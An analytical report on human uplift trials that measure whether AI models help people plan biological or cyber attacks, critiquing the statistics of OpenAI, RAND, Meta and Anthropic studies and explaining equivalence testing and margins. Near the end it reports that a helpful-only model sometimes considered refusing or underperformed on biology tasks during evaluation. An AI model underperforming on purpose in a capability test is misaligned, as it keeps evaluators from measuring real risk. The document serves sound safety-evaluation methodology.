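Three studies from 2024 tested models that are now long outdated, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. But their designs show how a trial can assign people a single model and still leave its effect unclear.

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. Participants had five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

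With about 25 people per group, a trial has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. If GPT-4 did help the experts more, the trial can't show whether the reason was their training or the missing safeguards.

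In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided twelve teams of three people among four attack scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had language model A, and one also had language model B. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

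Each model's result comes from only four teams, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. The design could isolate one model's effect, but RAND identified the models only as "LLM A" and "LLM B", so nobody outside the study could link that effect to a product.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a hacking trial that Meta ran with 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. They attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then a similar one with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices got significantly further with the model. But everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have inflated its measured benefit and tiredness could have reduced it.

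Cyber trials of this kind are still rare compared with tests of models working alone. Anthropic's cyber evaluations of its 2026 models, for instance, rely mainly on automated tests in which the model looks for software flaws and tries to exploit them.

### A laboratory pilot with o1

Los Alamos National Laboratory published a pilot study of hands-on work in December 2025. Staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker, and they succeeded if a chemical analysis detected it. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use OpenAI's o1. Too few people took part for the results to reach statistical significance.

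The pilot's design still matters because it combined bench work with a single named model. The much larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offered several models, so it can't measure how much a single model adds.

### One protocol task, five Claude models

Anthropic has run the same kind of trial with several of its models. Biologists with doctorates write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Nobody carries the protocol out. Graders award points for its content and count up to 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring.

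Participants use what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model, an earlier snapshot without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models.

| Claude model | People with the model | People with internet only | Days allowed | Average score (0 to 1) | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
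| Sonnet 3.7 | not given | not given | not given | 0.403 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | not given | not given | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 0.668, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | possibly 6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 3 | not given | 4.3 |

Critical failures in the last column appear to fall by more than half from top to bottom, as the models improve. Better models probably explain some of that fall, but the table combines several trials held under different conditions, and the first three rows show how much those conditions can matter.

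Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 expresses uplift as a ratio, the average score with the model divided by the average score with the internet alone. The ratios are 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Dividing each model's score by its ratio recovers the score of its control group:

0.403 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.31, 0.498 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 0.27 and 0.668 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.34.

The groups with Claude scored 0.17 higher in the Opus 4.5 trial than in the Opus 4 trial, but the control groups, which didn't have Claude, also rose by about 0.07. Anthropic attributes the control groups' rise to people having four days in the later trial instead of two. Subtracting that rise leaves about 0.10 that could be due to the newer model.

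Anthropic correctly compared each model with its own control group. It had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign, and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Using the control group from the Opus 4 trial would have put the ratio above that threshold, at about 2.4, but would have attributed the effect of two extra days to Claude. Even the correct figure is too close to 2 for a trial of 21 people to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

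In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed the Opus 4.5 group's score as 0.61 instead of 0.668 and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. Anthropic gave no reason for the changes. Harsher grading alone wouldn't explain them, because the lower score makes the model look less helpful while the drop in failures makes it look more helpful. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio falls from 1.97 to about 1.80, and the improvement on Opus 4 shrinks from about 0.10 to about 0.05.

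### The effect of Opus 4.5

Despite these problems, the Opus 4.5 result is one of the better-supported in the series. Both groups had the same task and the same four days, and their average scores differed by about 0.33. Anthropic's account of the results includes no confidence interval, but by a rough calculation, with groups of 10 and 11 people, a difference of 0.33 is statistically significant unless the standard deviation of individual scores is above about 0.36. That would be unusually wide, since scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.29.

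With the later score of 0.61, the difference falls to about 0.27 and the limit to about 0.30, which is still a wider spread than one would expect. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.5, without safeguards, helped these biologists write better protocols than they would have with the internet alone.

How much the model helped is less certain. If the standard deviation were 0.15, for example, the 95% interval around the original difference would run from about 0.19 to 0.47. This also assumes the two groups were alike to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't mention assigning people at random.

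### The Mythos Preview trial

The most detailed results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each person had 16 hours, which they could spread over three days. Graders used a 96-point scale and the 18 critical failures.

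People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group produced "significantly better protocols" than the internet-only group, but its written account doesn't include the internet-only group's average, a P value or the name of a statistical test.

If "significantly" has its statistical meaning, the difference from the control group must have been large. With 12 people in one group and 6 in the other, an ordinary test finds a significant difference only when the averages differ by at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Such a result is good evidence that the model helped but a poor estimate of how much, because small trials reach significance mostly when chance has inflated the measured effect.

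Anthropic claims only that people with Mythos Preview did better on average than people with Opus 4.6. The gap of 2.3 failures would be statistically significant if the standard deviation of individual results were below about 2.6. It may have been, but the Opus 4.6 group's results were evidently spread out, since they averaged 6.6 failures and the best protocol had just two. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group also had two.

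No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures, any one of which is enough to ruin the procedure. The trial found that the model improved the quality of protocols, but they still wouldn't have worked. Because nobody succeeded with or without the model, the trial doesn't provide an estimate of how much it raises anyone's chance of success.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with a wider set of tools. These averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the protocols people wrote with the model's help, and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human results. Five attempts are too few to show that the model does better alone, but they suggest that these biologists added little to what it could already write. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, by contrast, people using the models did far worse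 than the models alone.

### Whether the groups were comparable

A fair comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 needs similar people working at the same time under the same rules. The April results probably compare a new group with an earlier one. Anthropic had already published the Opus 4.6 group's average of 6.6 failures in February 2026, and the first early version of Mythos Preview didn't become available for wide use inside the company until 24 February.

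It is unclear which trial the six people with only the internet took part in. According to Anthropic, the Opus 4.6 trial in February had its own control group, which also worked over three days, but the April results include only one three-day control group. If that group is the one from February, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with people from an earlier trial. If it is a new one, the February control group is missing from the April results.

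Working at different times need not matter much when the task and the grading stay the same. But one result in the series suggests that something besides the model affects the outcome. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5 (6.6 compared with 5.6). The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, though Anthropic reports 16 hours of working time for both groups.

Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful with this task. It scored 0.79 on one of Anthropic's automated virology tests, compared with 0.845 for Opus 4.5, although it did about as well or slightly better on another. Alternatively, the ten people who used Opus 4.5 may have been more skilled by chance, or the extra day or a change in grading may have helped them. With ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could easily be luck.

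If luck or changed conditions can produce a gap of one failure between two models, they could also explain part of the 2.3-failure gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.5 is smaller, at 1.3 failures. The human trials alone don't establish that Mythos Preview is the most helpful of the three, though it may well be, since it also scored highest on most of the automated biology tests.

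Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the trial tested biologists with doctorates. Beginners might gain more from the model because they have more to learn, or less because they are worse at spotting its mistakes.

### Trials of planning and design

Anthropic has also tested more open-ended work. To test Claude Opus 4.6, it divided twenty molecular biologists with doctorates into a group with the model and an internet-only control group. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological methods. The group with the model scored about twice as high on average, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

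The doubling suggests that the model helped with this kind of writing, but the ratio is hard to interpret without a confidence interval or a measure of spread. Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. If each group had about ten people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The newer model could therefore have been considerably better or worse without the trial detecting it.

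Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a small trial with Mythos 5. (Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general release.) Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently on plans involving a new chemical agent, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but publishes no scores for either group.

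A trial this small can only just reach statistical significance. Pairing each of the seven people who had the model with each of the three who didn't gives 21 pairs, and a standard rank-based test gives a significant result only if the person with the model did better in at least 20 of them. Anthropic may have seen such a result, or it may have used "significant" in its everyday sense.

The published descriptions of other studies that Anthropic calls uplift trials mention no comparison group. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams of three. Each team had a biologist, a person with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models, and every plan had critical gaps.

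In these studies, no one produced a sound plan with the models' help, but the studies had no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift. The Mythos 5 teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning, but those ratings depend on the teams' own opinion of how they would have done without help.

### Matching specialists with generalists

Anthropic considers another exercise its strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare experts. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with a partner skilled at using language models. Each pair used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

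Anthropic takes this to suggest that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but six pairs is a very small sample. If all the pairs were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. A sample this small could also hide a modest advantage for specialists.

The larger problem is that no pair worked without the model. Specialists presumably would have done better than generalists with only the internet, but the exercise didn't test by how much. The graders estimated that producing the same work without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days. That estimate is an expert guess, and it doesn't measure how good a plan each kind of biologist would have written without AI in the same 16 hours.

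When Anthropic repeated the exercise with the newer Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams this time scored slightly higher on average than three generalist teams. However, graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Replacing one or two biologists could have reversed the result of either trial, so the change isn't good evidence that Mythos 5.1 does less than Mythos 5 to close the gap between generalists and specialists.

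Both exercises fit the idea that a generalist with a strong model can sometimes match a specialist who has the same model. To show that the model is the reason, Anthropic would need four groups: specialists and generalists, each with and without the model. The amount by which the model narrows the gap between specialists and generalists would then be its uplift for generalists minus its uplift for specialists.

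### Newer models and fewer trials

Anthropic doesn't list the virology-protocol task among its evaluations for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so the Mythos Preview trial is the latest in that series. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group that used only the internet. The evidence from people consists of the crop exercise, attempts by some of Anthropic's scientific fellows to design a harmful agent, and ratings by outside experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model.

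The experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 (no more than a simple web search would provide) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Such ratings can reveal strengths and weaknesses that a score would miss. But each rating compares what happened with what one person imagines would have happened without the model, and the three chemists' ratings spanned almost the whole scale.

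Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort when an older model has already led the company to apply strong safeguards. For example, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the same classification it gives Mythos 5. But the policy also means that Anthropic can release a newer Claude model without directly measuring its uplift. It then classifies the model based on automated tests, expert opinion and the model's resemblance to earlier ones.

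### What readers cannot check

Readers have to guess even the number of participants in the protocol trials of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. If each protocol's count of critical failures was a whole number, an average of 9.57 fits a group of 7, an average of 8.36 fits a group of 11, and neither average fits any other group size below 14. This reasoning fails if Anthropic averaged the counts of several graders, because a protocol's count could then be a fraction.

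Across the series, the published descriptions leave out whether Anthropic assigned people to groups at random, whether graders knew who had used Claude, and how the company kept the control groups from using AI. They also omit individual scores and how Anthropic recruited participants. Withholding parts of the task and the scoring guide is sensible, since they might help someone build a weapon. Publishing group sizes, standard deviations and the method of assignment would not carry that risk, and it would let readers calculate the missing confidence intervals.

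The results also may not apply exactly to the finished model, because human trials take time and Anthropic runs them on an earlier snapshot. For Mythos Preview, automated tests made Anthropic confident that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to those of the finished model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't directly compare the helpful-only version with the final one, though it expected them to be similar. It also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this had only a minor effect on its conclusions, but any such behavior would make the measured uplift too small.

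Outsiders have begun to raise some of these concerns. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but objects that this judgment depends heavily on subjective grading by what may be fewer than ten experts. It also points out that Anthropic let outside organisations examine the model for other risks, such as those from AI acting autonomously, but disclosed no similar check for chemical and biological risks.

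The review proposes that an independent assessor see all the unpublished data behind the decision, question the company and publish a conclusion. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. An assessor with that access could quickly establish whether the six people in the Mythos Preview control group were the same six who took part in February.

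## What a null result can rule out

Researchers use "no significant uplift" for three different findings. A trial may have failed to show that uplift differs from zero, measured an uplift close to zero, or ruled out uplift as large as the margin. Only the third finding supports a no-uplift verdict.

Four invented trials show how these findings come apart. The margin in each is 5 percentage points.

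| People per group | Successes without and with the model | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | 5-point uplift ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 and 3 | 0 (−9.3 to +9.3) | No | No |
| 100 | 10 and 18 | +8 (−1.6 to +17.6) | No | No |
| 423 | 28 and 34 | +1.4 (−2.1 to +4.9) | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 330 and 400 | +1.4 (+0.4 to +2.4) | Yes | Yes |

The trial with 50 people per group measured no uplift, but its data are compatible with a true uplift of 9 points. The trial with 100 per group measured an uplift above the margin, but its result is still null. Only the trial with 423 per group, of the three with null results, supports a no-uplift verdict. The largest trial found a real uplift that is too small to matter.

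Real trials have produced null results like the one with 100 people per group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists one in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored on average 1.7 times as high as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A summary that reported only "no significant uplift" would omit the size of that difference.

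### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance if a worthwhile difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

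A treatment can save lives even when most small trials of it give null results. Researchers who pooled 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Only five of those trials had been statistically significant on their own, and Altman and Bland blame this for a long delay before doctors recognized the main drug's value.

Researchers still commonly make the mistake of concluding that there is no effect because a result was non-significant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

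Treating a null result as permission to release something is a more dangerous mistake. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives the example of an update that makes an AI system worse by 0.20 on some measure, when the most that would be tolerable is 0.05. The test has a standard error of 0.10. A developer who releases the update unless the test detects excessive harm would release it about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a developer who releases it only if the test shows that the harm is tolerable.

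### Testing against the margin

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is zero. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the effect is large enough to matter, and they need evidence to conclude that it is smaller.

The usual procedure, which Lakens explains, uses two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a lower and an upper bound for effects too small to matter. They then check whether the result is surprisingly high for a true effect at the lower bound and surprisingly low for one at the upper bound. If it is both, they conclude that the true effect lies between the bounds.

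Lakens applies this to a psychology experiment that tried to replicate a finding that exposure to organic food makes people harsher moral judges. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.13. The bounds were −0.384 and 0.384 points. The difference was about 3.1 standard errors above the lower bound and 2.7 below the upper one, which was enough to reject an effect of 0.384 points or more in either direction.

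A no-uplift verdict needs only the test against the upper bound, because a model that makes people worse at a harmful task does not add to the danger. Drug researchers call this kind of one-sided comparison a non-inferiority test, since they use it to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. For the trial with 423 people per group, it works like this:

1. Before seeing any data, the researchers fix the margin at 5 points. They also accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true uplift is exactly 5 points.
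2. They subtract the control group's success rate from the treatment group's: 8.0% − 6.6% = 1.4 points.
3. They calculate the standard error of that difference, which is 1.8 points.
4. They divide the distance between the margin and the estimate by the standard error: (5 − 1.4) ÷ 1.8 = 2.0.
5. They compare the answer with 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. Because 2.0 is higher, they reject an uplift of 5 points or more.

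A confidence interval gives the same result. A one-sided 5% test rules out an effect as large as the margin when the upper end of the 90% interval, here 4.4 points, is below the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a stricter 2.5% test, which requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below the margin. The invented trial narrowly passes that test too, with an upper end of 4.9 points.

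Kelly and colleagues suggest considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect, and they want every abstract to state whether the trial tested for a difference, non-inferiority or equivalence. Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test after any non-significant result. Small trials tend to produce null results, so a developer can get a reassuring result by running one if a null result counts as a pass. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is smaller than a set margin, which a small trial usually can't provide even when the model is harmless.

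If nobody fixed a margin in advance, researchers can still report the smallest margin their data would exclude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this to avoid choosing a threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the 95% interval was 6.9 points, so the data exclude a 10-point uplift from the whole set of models but not a 5-point one. Readers can compare 6.9 points with whatever margin they think is right, but someone still has to choose one before making a decision.

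### Power calculated after the trial

Researchers with a null result sometimes calculate their trial's power, hoping to show that it would have found an effect if there had been one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this calculation adds no information if it uses the effect that the trial observed, because the answer then depends entirely on the P value. The invented trial with 100 people per group has a P value of about 0.10, so its power calculated this way is about 37%. A trial of 10,000 people with the same P value would get the same answer.

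A power calculation based on some other effect size can mislead too. Hoenig and Heisey give an example that we can restate as a trial measuring an uplift of 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to +4.01. The data have not ruled out a true uplift of 4 points, because 4 lies inside the interval, even though the trial had about 97% power to detect an uplift of that size and its result was not significant.

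Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that a power calculation is not invalid just because someone makes it after a study. That is right when the effect size comes from outside the data. For instance, Hong and colleagues' recalculation usefully shows that their trial could easily have missed a doubling. But the upper end of the interval is a better guide to how large the uplift might be, because it reflects the trial's results.

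### How many people it takes

Suppose the success rate is p in both groups, so the model truly adds nothing, and the margin is m. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, the number of people in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m².

With the laboratory trial's control rate of 6.6%, ruling out a 10-point rise takes

n = 8.56 × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 106.

Ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 423 people per group, or 846 in total. That is four times the 212 needed to rule out a 10-point rise. The laboratory trial had 153 people, fewer than either total.

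These numbers assume that the model adds nothing. Ruling out a 5-point effect takes a much larger study if the model has a small, tolerable effect. If it adds 2 points, for example, researchers have to distinguish 2 from 5 instead of 0 from 5, and the required sample size rises to about 1,335 per group.

Power also means something different here than in an ordinary trial. In a test against the margin, power is the chance of clearing a harmless model, so low power mainly hurts the developer. The 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model at the margin protects the public.

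### When almost nobody succeeds

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when successes are rare. Suppose 0.1% of people succeed without AI, and researchers want to rule out a tenfold rise to 1%. The formula gives 211 people per group. But if the model didn't help, nobody in either group would succeed in about two thirds of trials that size. The estimated standard error would then be zero, which wrongly implies that the uplift is known exactly. If the model did raise the success rate to 1%, there would still be a 12% chance that none of the 211 people using it succeeded, more than double the test's intended 5% error rate.

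When none of n people succeed, an exact calculation can still give an upper limit for the true success rate, p. The chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 77 people succeed, the limit is 3 ÷ 77, or about 3.9% (3.8% without the rule's rounding). That is 39 times the control rate of 0.1%, so zero successes can be compatible with a very large relative increase.

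A trial the size of the laboratory trial would have almost no chance of detecting the tenfold rise. If none of the 76 people in one group succeeded, at least six of the 77 in the other would have to succeed for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. At a true success rate of 1%, six or more of the 77 would succeed in fewer than one trial in 7,000. A trial would need roughly 1,400 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise.

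Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests that send harmful requests to a model. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. Kaur shows that the rarer the harm, the weaker the evidence from a clean result, until no test of practical size is informative. She leaves human trials to later work, but the problem is at least as hard there, since 520 participants cost far more than 520 prompts.

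Having each person attempt several tasks helps, but less than having a different person attempt each one. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of results from each person and r is the correlation between them. If each person attempts ten tasks and the correlation is 0.1, the correction is 1.9, so one person's ten results contain about as much information as one result from each of five people.

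### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can be a difference in success rates or a ratio between them. Which one is stricter depends on the control group.

| Success rate without AI | Limit with a 5-point margin | Limit with a margin of twice the control rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 6.6% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| 55% | 60% | 110%, which is impossible |

A margin of 5 percentage points would allow a 50-fold increase in the success rate on a very hard task. If the limit were a doubling instead, every model would pass on an easy task, because the success rate there is too high to double. Ruling out a doubling also takes far more people when success is rare. If the model has no effect, it takes about 500 people per group when the control group's success rate is 6.6%, and more than 35,000 when it is 0.1%.

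Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. They suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded, a ratio of 5 would mean that 33% succeeded with AI. A developer who treated anything below a fivefold rise as acceptable could approve a model that raised the success rate by 25 percentage points.

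If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if success without AI is impossible, but in a small trial the ratio can also be infinite because one person in the AI group succeeded by luck and nobody in the control group succeeded.

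The absolute difference reflects the harm more directly than the ratio does, because it gives the number of extra people who succeed out of every hundred who try. The ratio is still worth reporting, since a large ratio may be an early sign of a growing ability when the absolute numbers are still tiny.

### Partial progress

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by recording how far everyone gets. Suppose a task has five steps, and 58% of the people who reach each step complete it. About 6.6% then complete all five. If a model raises the rate at the first step to 90% and changes nothing else, the share who finish the task rises to 10.2%. Detecting that rise with 90% power requires about 1,225 people per group, while detecting the change at the first step requires only about 35.

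However, the people the model helps past the first step may be the least able, and all of them might fail at the next one. The completion rate would then stay at 6.6% even though more people had passed the first step. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory trial's molecular cloning task, where the treatment group's early lead had disappeared by the last step.

Measuring partial progress can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model helps only with the fifth step, raising its success rate from 58% to 90%, completion again rises to 10.2%. The share of people reaching each earlier step doesn't change, so a trial that measured only early progress would show no effect.

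Medical researchers face the same issue when they measure blood pressure instead of deaths, for example. Kaur notes that such a substitute supports a claim about the final outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar check for harmless stand-in tasks, and recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the stand-in and uplift on the task of concern. That is a low threshold for clearing a model, because such a correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

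Clear uplift at an early step of a task is a good reason to investigate further. Finding no clear uplift at that step is evidence of no uplift on the whole task only if researchers have shown that progress at that step predicts completion.

### Choosing the margin

No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so a developer who wants to rule out uplift has to specify how much. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model needed stronger safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule out the need. Anthropic later explained that better results on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic technical backgrounds. It is right that the developer should have to show stronger safeguards are unnecessary before going without them. But without a numerical margin, outsiders can't tell what result would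 have been good enough.

A margin should come from the harm at stake. Suppose that 200 people a year would attempt some attack, and that 1 in 100 of those able to do the laboratory task would go on to cause serious harm. A model that added 5 points on the task would lead to

200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1

extra cases a year, or one every ten years. If that is the most the public should have to accept, the margin is 5 points.

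Nobody knows such numbers precisely, and the margin is very sensitive to them. If 1 in 10 would go on to cause harm instead of 1 in 100, the margin falls to half a point, and the trial needs about 42,200 people per group instead of 423. No realistic trial could be that large, so the developer could not use one to support a no-uplift verdict and would have to apply safeguards or rely on other evidence. It would be wrong to widen the margin just because the correct one is too expensive to test.

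Lakens suggests that psychology researchers with no better basis for choosing bounds set them at the smallest effect they have the resources to study. He says this doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone else. In a safety test, the same approach would reward a developer for running a small trial, because fewer participants would mean a wider margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computer scientists and engineers, recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number.

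Lakens notes that regulators often set the bounds in drug development. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly want regulators to set uplift thresholds that trigger closer oversight. How much extra risk the public should bear is a political judgment, and a company selling the model is badly placed to make it. Developers can still contribute evidence about how people use their models, and outside experts can estimate how often success at a task would lead to harm.

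*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, extends the idea of a margin fixed in advance to several warning levels. This would leave less room for motivated reasoning after the results are known.

### The Bayesian alternative

A test against the margin limits how often researchers would wrongly clear a model whose true effect equals the margin. It does not give the probability that this particular model is dangerous, which researchers can estimate with Bayesian methods. These combine the data with a prior, which describes how likely each possible effect seemed beforehand.

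For simplicity, suppose a model adds either nothing or exactly 5 points. The results of the trial with 423 people per group are about 5.4 times as likely if it adds nothing as if it adds 5 points. Multiplying the prior odds that it adds nothing by 5.4 gives the updated odds.

| Probability of a 5-point uplift before the trial | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 63% |

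All three rows use the same data, which passed the 5% test. Someone with good reason to expect uplift, perhaps because a similar model had already shown it, should still think uplift is more likely than not.

Kaur shows how to turn such probabilities into a decision. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the data would have to be 100 times as likely under no uplift as under uplift, and here they are 5.4 times as likely. In this simplified example, a trial with about 455 people per group would reach that standard if both groups had a 6.6% success rate. If the starting probability of uplift were 90%, the data would have to be 900 times as likely under no uplift.

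The prior matters most when success is rare, because the data then contain little information. If none of 77 people succeed, a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely gives a 46% probability that the true rate is above 1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 21%. The results differ this much even though statisticians use both priors when they want the prior to have little influence. A developer could also choose an optimistic prior on purpose, so a report should show the result under several priors, including a sceptic's.

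### Testing many models

Each model that a developer tests is another chance for a false clearance. Suppose ten models all have a true uplift exactly at the margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

The calculation is the same for a developer who tests one such model ten times and publishes only the best result. Registering every trial in advance would let outsiders see how many there were.

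One remedy is to allow each of the ten tests only a 0.5% chance of false clearance, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. For a 5-point margin and a control rate of 6.6%, this raises the number of people needed in each group from 423 to about 734. If the models share a control group, their errors are no longer independent, because an unusually successful control group makes every model look less helpful. The chance of at least one false clearance is therefore lower, but several models may wrongly pass together.

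Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, arguing that strict ones can hide real risks. That advice suits tests that look for uplift, where a stricter correction makes it harder to raise an alarm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* similarly notes that a stricter standard for detecting harm makes it easier for a model update to pass. When the aim is to show that uplift is below the margin, a stricter correction protects the public by making it harder to clear a model.

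A developer may also test one model on several tasks and clear it only if it passes every test. Adding tests does not raise the risk of a false clearance above 5%, because a model at or above the margin on any task has at most a 5% chance of passing that task's test. But it does make harmless models more likely to fail. With five independent tests that each have 90% power, a model that adds nothing passes all five only 59% of the time.

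## From a null result to a verdict of no uplift

In the invented trial with 423 people per group, the model (call it X) raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, and the test ruled out a rise of 5. That result concerns one set of volunteers, doing a few tasks over a few weeks. A developer who wants to conclude that X's uplift is below the margin outside the trial too has to accept seven premises:

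1. The interval for the uplift lies below the margin, and no flaw in the trial has pushed it down.
2. The model in the trial is the one people use.
3. Participants got as much out of the model as the people of concern would.
4. Participants resemble those people.
5. The tasks cover the routes to harm that matter.
6. The control group had what a misuser would have without the model.
7. The result will still hold when users and tools have improved.

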